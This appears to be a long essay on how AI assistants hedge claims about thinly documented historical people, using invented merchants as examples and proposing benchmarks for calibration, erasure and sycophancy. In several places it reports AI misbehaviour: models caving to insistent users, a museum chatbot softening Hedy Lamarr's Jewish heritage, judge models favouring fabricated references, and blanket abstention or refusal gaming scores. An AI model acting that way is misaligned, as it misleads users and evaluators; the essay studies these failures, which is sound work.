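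Language models' failure to express doubt may begin in pretraining. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on classical Chinese, with no post-training. It developed an internal signal of doubt that grew stronger during training, but it never expressed doubt in words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes one way to teach models to do this, by matching each hedge to the probability that people usually take it to mean.

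Even if a model's hedges perfectly matched its own uncertainty, they would not address three of the four doubts. A model repeats a much-copied story consistently, so such a model would tell it without a hedge. Only checking where the story came from can show that the record is thin.

### How readers understand a hedge

Readers don't agree on what these words mean. On average, people take "very likely" to mean about 85%, "somewhat likely" 59% and "not likely" 21%, according to figures that *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiled from earlier studies. Some words vary widely in use, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%.

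An assistant that translates its answer word for word may change how sure it sounds. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed hedged answers to native speakers of seven languages and asked them to give a range for how confident the AI seemed. The ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the weakest hedges than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers heard less in the strongest. Each language had only seven to ten participants, so the exact differences are uncertain.

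*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models take probability words to mean higher probabilities than people do, with the widest gap for "possible". If a historian writes that a love affair is possible, an assistant summarising the article may make the claim stronger.

People also interpret a hedge differently depending on what it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites experiments in which people took the same word to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. A reader who thinks love between men was very rare in the Middle Ages may therefore read "probably lovers" as a weaker claim about two men than about a man and a woman. Nobody seems to have tested this with claims about historical people.

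Giving the reason along with the hedge avoids some of these problems, because readers differ much less over what "one enemy reported it" means than over what "probably" means.

A percentage isn't necessarily more accurate than a word, though it looks more precise. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 fairly small models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and found that the models' percentages were less well calibrated than their verbal hedges. The models also tended to give multiples of five. A percentage can still help a user who has to make a decision, such as a curator with a threshold in mind. An assistant that gives one should call it a rough judgement, since nobody can check a figure like Dahl's 70%.

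### Too many hedges

Yona and colleagues point out that hedging is uninformative when a model hedges everything equally. If all ten sentences of an answer contain "may", the reader can't tell which one is really doubtful.

An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much the placement of hedges matters. When hedges appeared on exactly the turns that an AI partner had got wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the AI placed hedges based on its own uncertainty, it flagged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the flagged wrong turns fell only from 57% to 41%, and acceptance of correct turns fell by 18 points. Neither of these two changes was statistically significant, but they suggest that a misplaced hedge can make people less likely to accept something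 true.

It is less clear whether readers stop noticing hedges when there are many. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short pieces of advice with and without disclaimers. Trust was fairly high throughout, averaging 3.9 out of 5, and moving the disclaimer or making it bolder had no significant effect. Some people took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

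The disclaimer results are weak evidence for hedging sparingly. People who had seen no disclaimer gave an average of 3.12 out of 5 when asked how much it had influenced them, so the question can't have measured what it was meant to. The disclaimers were also general, and a reader learns nothing about Elagabalus in particular from a notice that "AI can make mistakes". The better argument for hedging sparingly is that readers can then see which claim is weak.

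### Leaving out what the model doubts

Another approach is to drop doubtful claims instead of hedging them. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, published a method in May called calibration-aware generation, which lets a model think freely but makes it choosy about what goes into the answer. The training works like this:

1. The model answers about 5,000 everyday questions, writing out its reasoning before each answer.
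2. Software splits each step of the reasoning into separate claims and looks for evidence with a search engine. A step's score is the share of its claims that the evidence supports.
3. Steps that score above a threshold get the label "reliable", and the rest get "unreliable".
4. GPT-5 rewrites each answer, keeping what came from reliable steps and removing or softening the rest. Its instructions forbid it to add anything.
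5. The model trains on the questions, the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers.
6. Some of the smaller models then get a further round, in which they write their own answers and a larger model, already trained this way, corrects their choice of each word.

After training, the model no longer needs the search engine or GPT-5. It labels each step of its reasoning and builds its answer mainly from the steps it labels reliable. If asked about Rykener, it might label the confession reliable and the mayor's name unreliable, and then leave out the mayor.

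Luo and colleagues scored answers on a scale of 0 to 100 that rewards both accuracy and the amount of correct information. Their method raised the average score over five benchmarks from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B. On biographies, the benchmark closest to questions about historical people, Llama's score rose from 48.2 to 61.1 and Qwen's from 43.5 to 54.7. A rival method that trained models to decline questions lowered the scores, to 24.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, because declining a whole question also leaves out the parts the model could have answered correctly.

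The models had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much the method would help a leading assistant. Searching made a far bigger difference than the method did. With retrieved documents, the ordinary Qwen3-14B scored 87.6 on biographies, and calibration-aware generation added just over two points.

The method's second step causes a more serious problem for thinly sourced claims. A story that a thousand websites have copied from one chronicle would pass the search and count as reliable, while a correct reading of an untranslated letter would fail because no website mentions it. The model would learn to state the story and to leave out the reading without telling the user.

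The scoring wouldn't reveal the loss, because an answer gets full marks for information once it contains a set number of supported claims. A biography of Anne Lister could reach that number with her travels and coal mines, without mentioning any of the women she loved. With this method, answers from the Qwen models became 56–63% shorter. It suits doubts about whether the assistant correctly remembers details such as names, dates and shelf marks. When the doubt comes from the historical record, the scholarship or the label applied to the person, the assistant should usually keep the claim and give the reason for doubting it.

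### Two merchants and one letter

After tracing a claim to its origin, an assistant can usually answer in this order: the best-supported statement, the source and its date, the main dispute, its confidence, and what it couldn't check. A user who reads only the first sentence then learns something true. The source comes before the dispute because the dispute is about the source. The assistant's confidence comes after both so that the user has seen enough to disagree with it.

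Suppose a user asks, "Were Hinrik Sasse and Tideke Lomann a gay couple?" They are invented Lübeck merchants, known only from a letter in Middle Low German that Hinrik wrote in 1441, when Tideke was away in Riga. After a page about the wax they own jointly, Hinrik calls Tideke *alderleveste*, "dearest of all", and complains that their bed is cold. Karl Voss printed the letter in 1902 without translating it and took it for an expression of friendship. In 2009 another historian, Anna Reuter, argued that it was a love letter.

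An overstated answer might be:

> Yes. Hinrik Sasse and Tideke Lomann were a gay couple in medieval Lübeck. In their love letters, they called each other "beloved" and longed to share a bed again.

There is only one letter, and it isn't from Tideke, so nobody knows what he called Hinrik or what he longed for. Writing "love letters" assumes that Reuter is right without mentioning her, and "beloved" is the warmest translation. The user also has no date or name to look up.

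An erasing answer might be:

> No, they were business partners. Merchants of the period often shared beds and wrote to each other warmly, so it would be a mistake to read anything romantic into their letter.

This sounds more scholarly, and each fact in it is true in the example. But the custom of sharing beds only weakens the evidence for a love affair and isn't evidence against one. The answer also leaves out the historian who disagrees and the two phrases that would let the user judge.

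A good answer might be:

> A letter of 1441 shows that Hinrik Sasse and Tideke Lomann were business partners who shared a bed, but not whether they were lovers. Writing from Lübeck to Tideke in Riga, Hinrik calls him "dearest of all" and complains that their bed is cold. Anna Reuter, a historian, reads it as a love letter. Karl Voss, who edited it in 1902, saw only friendship, because merchants often shared beds to save money. I think Reuter could be right, but this letter alone doesn't make her reading probable. I found no published translation, so I translated the quotations from Voss's edition. I haven't seen the manuscript.

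| Words in the answer | Why they are there |
|---|---|
| "business partners who shared a bed" | Both historians accept this, and it already tells the user more than "friends" would |
| "but not whether they were lovers" | It answers the question in the first sentence |
| "dearest of all" | The user can see what the argument is about |
| "because merchants often shared beds" | Voss gets his reason, so he doesn't look merely prudish |
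| "could be right, but … doesn't make it probable" | The chance is below half but worth taking seriously |
| "I translated the quotations myself" | A mistake in the translation could change everything else |

The answer doesn't discuss whether "gay" is the right word for men of 1441. That question would matter if we knew they were lovers, but here it would add a second doubt before the user had taken in the first. If the user asks, the assistant can explain that the letter contains nothing about whether either man also desired women.

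### When there is less room

Some formats leave no room for an explanation. If a user wants a one-word answer for a spreadsheet, the assistant can often choose a word that expresses the doubt, such as "unproven" for the merchants or "disputed" for the verb in Walatta Petros's biography. It can answer "yes" to whether Anne Lister loved women. If the spreadsheet accepts only yes or no, the assistant has to set a probability above which it answers "yes". With a threshold of 50%, the answer for the merchants is "no". The assistant should then tell the user, outside the spreadsheet, that this "no" means "not shown" and suggest adding a column for the evidence.

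A museum caption has room for two or three sentences, but visitors can't ask it questions. One for the letter might read:

> Writing to his business partner Tideke Lomann in 1441, Hinrik Sasse calls him "dearest of all" and complains that their bed is cold. Historians disagree about whether the two men were lovers.

The caption leaves out what the assistant didn't check, because the museum should check it before printing. The assistant should tell the curator separately that a specialist in Middle Low German needs to look at the translation.

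An assistant has to choose names and pronouns even when the user hasn't asked about gender. In a short answer about Rykener, it can avoid pronouns by using the surname and rewording a little. In a long biography this becomes clumsy, so the assistant should either choose a pronoun and explain the choice once, or use the user's. It shouldn't correct a user who writes "she" or "he", since the record doesn't settle the matter, but it also shouldn't treat the pronoun as evidence. In quotations it should keep the source's wording and bracket any pronoun the translator had to supply.

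If a teacher asks for a worksheet about the merchants for twelve-year-olds, the assistant should avoid questions with one correct answer, such as "Hinrik and Tideke were ____". It is better to print the two phrases and ask pupils what each could mean and what other document would help them decide. The answer key should accept "lovers" or "friends" from a pupil who gives a reason. The subject needs no special caution, because calling two men a couple involves no more sexual detail than calling a merchant and his wife a couple.

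If a user insists for the fifth time that Hinrik and Tideke were obviously lovers, or obviously weren't, the assistant has no more evidence than it had the first time. It should concede any good point but keep its estimate, without repeating the whole answer. New evidence, such as a second letter, would be a reason to change the estimate. If the user wants a speech arguing that the two were lovers, the assistant can write a one-sided one, as OpenAI's Model Spec allows, provided it presents the speech as an argument and invents no evidence.

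### Speaking as the dead person

Role-play is the hardest format because the usual signs of doubt disappear. "Hinrik may have loved Tideke" becomes "I loved Tideke", which sounds authoritative because a person normally knows his own feelings best. Having Hinrik say "We were only friends" would be just as much of an invention.

Museums, schools and apps now offer many chatbots that speak as historical people. One played Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-American actress and inventor, at an exhibition in Bergen in 2024. It ran on GPT-4o mini, with 64 instructions about her life and manner but no archive to consult. Lamarr was born in Vienna to Jewish parents, but the chatbot did not mention this unless a visitor asked very precisely. Asked about her heritage, it replied that this was "one of culture and resilience". It was instructed to mention that her parents had opposed her first marriage because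 of her husband's ties to Mussolini and Hitler, but it spoke only of a "difficult marriage". It also dated her film *Ecstasy* to the 1940s, although its instructions gave the correct date of 1933.

The chatbot softened one well-documented identity and got a date wrong while speaking as Lamarr. This was a single prototype on a small model that is now old, and better models probably follow such instructions more closely. But the designer had good records of Lamarr's life to draw on, while nearly everything a chatbot said as someone like Hinrik would be made up.

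The designer later suggested a chatbot that guides people through letters, patents and press cuttings instead of claiming to be Lamarr. That is the safest design when the record is thin. If a teacher still wants Hinrik to speak, the assistant can keep his answers on disputed matters close to his own words. Asked whether he loved Tideke, he might answer, "I called him dearest of all, and I told him our bed was cold." The assistant should then step out of the role to explain in one sentence that both phrases come from the letter and that historians disagree about what they mean.

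Fiction needs fewer caveats. A novelist who asks for a love scene between Hinrik and Tideke has already decided that they were lovers, so the assistant need only say once, before the scene, that the evidence is thin.

### Is careful wording a form of erasure?

Some people will object that this caution is a politer form of erasure. Few biographers write that a merchant "may have" loved his wife. If an assistant hedges about every same-sex couple and no others, its users will conclude that same-sex love in the past is always doubtful. The fall in acceptance of correct turns suggests that hedging also makes people less likely to accept true claims.

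The objection is right about Anne Lister, whose affairs with women an assistant can state without hedging. It is also right about vague phrases such as "close companions", which sound careful but give the user no specific claim to judge.

It is less convincing about the merchants, because dropping the hedge would mean claiming to know what happened in that bed. But the same standard has to apply to other couples. If Hinrik had written the letter to a woman called Taleke, the assistant should still say that the evidence is one letter, and it shouldn't call her his wife.

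The order of the answer helps too. The good answer begins with the business and the bed the two people shared, so the user learns about the relationship before the doubt. Opening with "There is no proof that they were lovers" would be equally accurate, but many users would stop reading there and remember the two only as colleagues.

### When should a weak claim go unmentioned?

The opposite objection is that mentioning a weak claim spreads it. Users may remember the claim and forget the caveat. They may also copy the claim onto a website without the caveat, and a later model may learn from the copy. News reports on the Suontaka grave study dropped its hedges in much the same way.

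The risk of being misquoted is a poor reason to refuse when a user asks about the claim, since a refusal leaves them with whatever version they heard. The assistant can reduce that risk by opening with the evidence. "Four letters by three political enemies are the only contemporary evidence that Lord Cornbury wore women's clothes" is harder to misquote than "Lord Cornbury may have worn women's clothes".

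The objection is stronger when nobody has asked. An assistant should then leave out a claim that rests only on a modern guess, such as a blogger's idea that an abbess loved another nun, with no document or scholarly argument behind it. It should also leave out a better-supported claim that is irrelevant to the question, such as the one about Hinrik's bed when somebody asks about the price of wax in Lübeck.

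A weak claim can be worth including because it is famous or because little else is known about the person. A biography of Cornbury should mention the story about his clothes, because many readers will have heard it and would otherwise take its absence as agreement or embarrassment. Hinrik's letter is the only source for his life, so a biography without its most personal lines would omit much of what we know about him.

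The equal standard applies here too, so an assistant that would leave out a rumour that a governor had a mistress because it is gossip should also leave out an equally weak rumour that he had a male lover.

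## How can this behaviour be measured?

Evaluators need many questions and a scoring rule that doesn't reward the wrong behaviour to tell whether an assistant treats a governor's rumoured mistress and his rumoured male lover alike.

Existing history tests mostly measure other abilities, and their results conflict. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compares five of them. Some suggest that language models have expert knowledge of history, while others show dramatic failures in historical reasoning.

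A high mark can also hide a model's failure to examine its sources, which is the weakness that matters most here. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from Poland's school-leaving history exam. The models scored close to full marks, but their mistakes included reasoning from what a source contained without examining the source itself. A model with this habit would treat Cassius Dio's anecdote as information about Elagabalus without considering why Dio told it.

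### Checking a biography claim by claim

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems of the time for biographies of 183 people. They split each biography into claims containing one piece of information each, and paid people to check every claim against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the start, so a test that asks only for short answers can miss errors.

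Those scores are now out of date, but the method is still a good way to catch fabrication. It is much worse at catching erasure, because it checks only what the biography contains. Suppose a biography of Michelangelo makes 40 correct claims about his sculptures and buildings but never mentions Tommaso Cavalieri. It scores 100%. A second biography makes the same 40 claims and adds three true ones about the poems to Cavalieri, but Wikipedia lacks one of them, so it scores lower, at 42 out of 43, or about 98%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later version of the method, notes the same limitation.

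The method doesn't catch overstatement reliably either. It counts a claim as supported if Wikipedia contains it, so if Wikipedia had copied the story about the invented duke's male lover, a biography could repeat it as fact without being marked down. Min and colleagues acknowledged assuming that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies because they expected few debatable statements in them. These assumptions are reasonable for claims about a footballer's transfers, but not for claims about Elagabalus's gender.

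### Asking about things that do not exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models on things that don't exist, so any description a model gave was made up. They recombined parts of real names to make new ones, such as the "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. That left 62,411 invented terms, events, places and works. They asked whether each thing existed, what it was, and when and where it began or took place. They used another model to classify each answer as an abstention or not.

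The wording of the question made a large difference. Six widely used small models treated the invented thing as real in 16.2% of answers when asked whether it existed, but in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the newest of the 23 models tested, accepted 6.3% of a sample of invented terms as real when asked directly, but explained 41.6% of them when asked what they meant. A history test should therefore ask "When did Matthias Orvel marry Peter?" as well as "Did Matthias Orvel exist?", because a model is more likely to make up a date when the question assumes the marriage happened.

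Bigger models weren't always safer, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model invented more than the 14-billion one. Even among abstentions, Jung and Gonen found false information about a related subject in 11 of the 64 they read closely.

Invented things are useful mainly as substitutes for obscure real ones, which are hard to collect in large numbers. In 64 comparisons, models that abstained more on invented things also abstained more on rare real ones, with a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 for common things. This suggests that an invented abbess could substitute for a real one whom hardly anybody has written about, but the benchmark didn't test this because Jung and Gonen left people out to avoid privacy problems.

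They also tested models without web search, and noticed that search often helps current chatbots recognise that a thing doesn't exist. A real but obscure abbess may be a harder case, because a search would return a page or two that the assistant could embellish.

An assistant that abstained on everything would get a perfect score on PhantomBench. The small models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on real, well-known ones. So a test also needs to include questions the assistant ought to answer, and its score needs to combine the results from both kinds of question.

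### Scoring that does not reward guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that guesses can then only gain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four of the best-known benchmarks all work this way. Kalai and colleagues, whose theorem links invention to facts that appear only once in the training text, propose a different rule. The test states a confidence threshold, t, and scores each answer like this:

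- a right answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points

If the threshold is 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure who questioned John Rykener can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. If it is 90% sure, it can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 75%, the expected gain and loss cancel out. An assistant should use the same threshold for a yes-or-no answer when a falsehood does three times as much harm as a withheld truth.

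Kalai and colleagues want the question itself to state the threshold, because the right level of caution depends on the penalty for an error. A tester can then repeat the questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points for an error, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence, but keeps this rule secret to measure how commercial products behave by default. Keeping the rule secret is closer to real use, since users rarely tell an assistant how sure it has to be, while stating it shows whether the assistant can adjust when they do.

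The size of the penalty for wrong answers affects how models rank. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) deducted 1 point per error on 6,000 difficult factual questions. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked ahead of GPT-5 and came first, despite answering 36% correctly to GPT-5's 39%, because it guessed less often. Most models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so a program that answered nothing would have come fourth out of 36.

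The rule suits questions with one right answer, such as the mayor's name. It can't score an answer about Elagabalus that attributes the story to one hostile witness, because such an answer isn't right, wrong or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these three categories are incomplete.

### A test of disputed events

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) introduces HistoricalMisinfo, the closest existing test to the one needed here. It tests whether models repeat official distortions of history. It covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions, with a factual version and a revisionist version of each. For the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, for example, the factual version is that a Soviet nuclear waste tank exploded and contaminated villages, while the revisionist version is that there was a small industrial accident.

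Ortu and colleagues turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a museum label, a social media post and a textbook chapter. Five mid-sized models answered all 5,500 prompts. Three other models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer was closer to the factual version.

With neutral prompts, between 10.6% (Grok-3-mini) and 31.6% (Mistral-7B) of the answers were no closer to the factual version than to the revisionist one. Most of these left out or softened the worst facts, or presented the two versions as equally valid, and few endorsed the revisionist version outright. Social media posts and museum labels were among the worst formats, and fact checks and textbook chapters among the best, so a test that used only plain questions would miss part of the problem.

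When the prompt asked for the revisionist version, the rate rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%. Some of that rise comes from assistants following instructions. The prompts asked for things like an article from a patriotic perspective, and an assistant that writes a one-sided article on request hasn't necessarily got the history wrong. It would be more worrying if the assistant presented the article as a neutral account or invented evidence for it.

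Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that no professional historians helped choose the events, write the two versions or judge the answers, and they call the benchmark a starting point. Only two of the 500 events date from before 1800, so the results are a weak guide to medieval subjects.

The penalty for false balance is a more basic problem. It is right for Holocaust denial, where one side is lying, but it works badly when competent scholars disagree. Anna Reuter reads the invented letter from Hinrik Sasse to Tideke Lomann as a love letter, and Karl Voss saw only friendship in it. A tester using this method would have to label one reading factual and the other revisionist. A careful answer that reported both could then fail either way, while a confident answer that happened to give the reading labelled factual would pass.

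### Building a test for claims about identity

A better test could give the assistant short files of invented documents about invented people. The assistant can't have memorised anything about these people, and the designer knows how the documents are related. One file might contain the court record and the letter about Ingrith Dahl. Another might contain five web pages all copied from the same will, to test whether the assistant counts them as five independent sources.

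A panel of historians would read the files first. Each would independently give probabilities for what the person did, what they felt and what their relationship with someone else was. They would also list what a good answer has to mention, such as a witness's motive. The questions in HiST-LLM, a benchmark about past societies by Hauser and colleagues (2024), distinguish "present" characteristics from "inferred present" ones, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's page on it. The panel could similarly distinguish what a document states from what a historian concludes from it.

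Modern labels need different treatment, because a probability that Dahl "was a lesbian" would mix the question of what she felt with the question of what the word means. The panel could instead note which labels would mislead a reader, and how.

The historians' time would be the main expense. If five of them each spent 15 minutes per file on 200 files, the work would take 250 hours in total.

| Part of the test | What the assistant gets | What it mainly detects |
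|---|---|---|
| Well-documented real people | A question about Anne Lister's affairs | Erasure and needless abstention |
| Invented people, no documents | A question that assumes a marriage | Fabrication |
| Invented people, with a file | A court record and a letter | Overstatement and erasure |
| Matched-evidence pairs | The same file with one identity changed | Unequal standards |
| Pressure | An insistent user, then a new document | Giving way and stubbornness |

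Matched-evidence pairs are what existing tests lack most. The two versions of Dahl's file would contain the same letter and differ only in whether the court fined her for living with Marta or Martin. If the assistant calls Martin her lover but Marta her close friend, the tester knows the change of name caused the difference.

The method works for religion too. In an Inquisition file, a cloth merchant who avoided pork and washed before praying might be accused of secret Judaism in one version and secret Islam in the other. The panel should check that both versions are believable for the period, since a careless swap can produce a document that no clerk would have written.

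*Unequal Voices* (2025) gives a reason to expect differences, because it found that models write recognisably different text in queer and non-queer contexts. Such differences aren't necessarily unfair, and the pairs would show whether models also require different amounts of proof.

Testers should also ask their questions in several languages. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that models gave different answers on disputed points of Romanian history when asked in Romanian, Hungarian or Russian. Their answers also changed with the format of the question, and even when the same question was repeated. If a tester asks once in English and once in Amharic and gets two different answers, they can't tell whether the language made the difference. Asking ten times in each language would show how much the answers vary by chance.

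### Pressure from the user

Many users will dispute an assistant's estimate. A good assistant keeps it when they merely insist and changes it when they bring evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) treats these as separate requirements, because a model could meet the first by ignoring everything the user provides.

*FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark, SycEval, for counting any change between a right and a wrong answer as sycophancy, meaning giving way to please the user. SycEval therefore marks down a model that corrects a real mistake after a valid objection just as it does one that caves in. Its challenges are still worth borrowing. They begin with plain contradiction, then add a claim of expertise, an argument and finally a made-up citation. For a historical claim, the citation could be to an article that Anna Reuter never wrote.

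*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model changes its answer because of pressure from the user or because of new information. The user's answer, the model's original answer and the answer supported by the new information are all different, so the tester can see which one the model followed.

The same idea works with probabilities. Suppose an assistant puts the chance that Hinrik and Tideke were lovers at 40%. The user then insists that they obviously were, and in the same message supplies a guild rule requiring travelling partners to share a bed and call each other "dearest". The assistant gave more weight to the user's insistence if its estimate rises, and to the guild rule if it falls. If the estimate stays at 40%, either the assistant ignored both or their effects cancelled out, and the tester can find out which by supplying them separately.

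The test should apply equal pressure in both directions. If an assistant raises its estimate that two people were lovers from 40% to 60% for a user who is sure they were, but doesn't lower it for a user who is sure they were friends, it has a bias that a one-sided test would miss. The wording has to match as well. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work showing that how much models give way depends on whether the user's view is phrased as a question or an assertion, so comparing "Weren't they lovers?" with "They were just friends" wouldn't be fair.

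### Comparing the assistant with the panel

The test can score the assistant by squaring the difference between its probability and the panel's, which makes one large error count for more than several small ones with the same total. It uses the panel's probability because it can't compare the answer with the truth. Nobody knows what a real Dahl felt, and there is no truth about the feelings of an invented one.

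A formula in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using models to estimate risks, helps justify this. If a share q of some group of claims is true and a forecaster gives each of them the probability p, then

average squared error against the truth = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Suppose the panel gives each of 100 claims a 30% chance of being true, and 30 of them are true. The first part of the formula is then 0.21 for every assistant, so their scores differ only in the second part, the squared distance from the panel's estimate. If the panel is well calibrated, ranking assistants by that distance therefore gives the same order as scoring them against the unknown truth.

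Squared error has a serious flaw as the only measure, though. If the panel of historians gives a claim a probability of 0.3, an assistant that overstates it at 0.9 scores (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36, where lower is better. An assistant that flatly denies the claim scores (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09, a quarter of the penalty, even though it rules out something the historians think has a 30% chance of being true.

Many thinly sourced claims about identity probably fall below 50%, so an assistant could score well by denying all of them. It would average 0.09 on claims the panel put at 30%. An assistant that read every file but missed the panel's figure by 35 points each time would score worse, averaging about 0.12.

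In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models the results of related biology experiments and asked how likely a hypothesis was. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could often rank true hypotheses above false ones. But their probabilities were so badly calibrated that, measured by squared error, the models did no better than a program that always answered 50%.

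Adding claims that the panel puts at 70% removes the advantage of denial. If half the claims are at 30% and half at 70%, an assistant that denies everything has an average squared error of 0.29. But an assistant that always says 50% averages 0.04, so the test would reward blanket hedging. Including some claims near 0% and 100% would help, and so would a separate score for whether the assistant ranks well-supported claims above weak ones. The tester should also report errors above the panel's estimates, which measure overstatement, separately from errors below them, which measure erasure.

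Another option is a logarithmic score, which penalises false certainty much more heavily. If the panel puts the probability at 30%, an answer of 90% scores about 1.03 points worse than the best possible score, and an answer of 1% scores about 0.78 worse. An answer of 0.1% scores 1.46 worse, making it the worst of the three. An answer of 0% gets an infinite penalty, which is too harsh for a model that has rounded down. Limiting answers to between 1% and 99% would avoid that, but would also penalise denial slightly less.

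Scoring the probability doesn't show whether the assistant told the user why the evidence is weak. An assistant could match the panel's 30% exactly and never mention Marta's name. The tester can check for this using the panel's list of things to mention. If an answer includes four of the six points on the list, the tester can report that alongside the squared error, but shouldn't average the two, because a long answer with good detail and a wildly wrong probability would then get a respectable score.

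A test also needs enough files to distinguish bias from chance. In the calibration tests of *Scalable Delphi*, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could appear to be off by 4 or 5 percentage points by chance with 40 tasks, but by only 0.6 points with 1,507. A test with 200 files could detect a model that denies everything, but probably not a slight bias against one identity.

### When the starting points differ

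The prior is higher for Martin than for Marta, so a tester can't just compare the final probabilities in the matched pairs.

The tester can instead measure how much the same evidence changes each probability. The assistant first gives a probability knowing only that Dahl shared a house with Marta, or with Martin. It then reads the letter and answers again. Suppose the probability rises from 5% to 20% for Marta and from 60% to 88% for Martin. That is a rise of 15 points for Marta and 28 for Martin, which looks unfair.

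The two changes are the same size in odds, so the assistant treated the letter as equally strong evidence in both cases. Marta's odds rose from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75. Martin's started at 3:2, and multiplying by 4.75 gives about 7:1, or 88%. If Marta's figure had risen only to 10%, her odds would have grown by a factor of about 2.1, and the assistant would have given the same words less than half the weight because a woman received them.

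Igoe and colleagues used the logarithm of the same measure to study how models respond to each new experiment. They found that models tend to change their estimates by more than the evidence justifies, and that the order of the experiments affects the result. A history test should therefore shuffle the documents in each file.

One weakness of comparing odds is that the same words may be stronger evidence in one version than in the other. If women of the period often called their friends "my only heart" but hardly ever used the phrase to a man they didn't love, the letter should move Martin's odds more. The panel would have to say how far it thinks the odds should move in each version.

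The assistant's first estimate could also reflect prejudice. An assistant that began at 0.1% for Marta and ended at 0.5% would have multiplied her odds by almost the same factor, so it would pass this part of the test while practically ruling her out. The tester should therefore also compare the first estimate with the panel's.

### Who marks the answers?

With thousands of answers in several languages, other models would do most of the marking. Simple text comparison would not be enough, because "They were probably lovers" and "They were probably not lovers" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* used some scores that measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, but relied only on a marking scheme for the tasks that required judgement about research.

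Models used to mark answers can penalise expressions of uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were right. Llama 3 8B, acting as the judge, accepted 95% of one set of correct answers before the phrases were added and 48% afterwards. A larger Llama model's acceptance rate fell only from 95% to 92%, and human markers judged the answers by whether they were right. These models are old, and current ones may be less affected, but a judge with this bias would reward overstatement in a test designed to discourage it.

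Other biases could distort a judge's scores in a similar way. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists preferences for a confident tone, long answers and answers from the judge's own model family. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that both model and human judges favour answers with made-up references. A judge with that bias might give a higher mark to an answer containing an invented letter by Rykener than to one correctly stating that there isn't any.

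Even judges without an obvious bias can disagree widely. In HistoricalMisinfo, one judge rated 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers to neutral prompts as non-factual, while another rated 28% of the same answers as non-factual. Taking a majority vote helped, matching the majority of five human markers 86% of the time. But that check covered only 30 answers, and the human markers agreed with one another only moderately.

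Narrow questions such as "Does the answer mention that Dio's patron was the next emperor?" would be easier to judge than "Is this a good answer?" and would rely less on the judge's taste. The judge should see the file and the panel's list so that it can spot any cited document that isn't in them. Testers could also check the judge by giving it the same answer with Marta's name and with Martin's, or with and without a justified hedge, and replace the judge if the marks differ for no good reason.

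Turning a written answer into a probability is harder. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has several models rate a sentence's confidence from 0 to 100 using only its wording, then combines their ratings. In tests by Liu and Cohan, however, models' ratings of how decisive a text sounded correlated with people's at only 0.51 to 0.64. Judging by wording alone also misses the kind of doubt that matters most here. For example, "The only witness was his enemy" contains no hedge, but it should lower a reader's confidence considerably.

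The safest method is probably to ask the assistant separately how likely a claim is to be true, then show a sample of its written answers to ordinary readers and ask them how likely the claim seems. If the assistant says 30% and readers come away thinking 70%, the wording is at fault. Readers vary widely in how they understand the same hedge, so each answer would need several readers.

### When historians are divided

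Sometimes the panel won't agree. Suppose two historians give a claim a 10% chance of being true and two give it 90%. The average is 50%, which none of them believes. If assistants are scored against the average, one that answers 50% will get a perfect score even if it has no information about the dispute.

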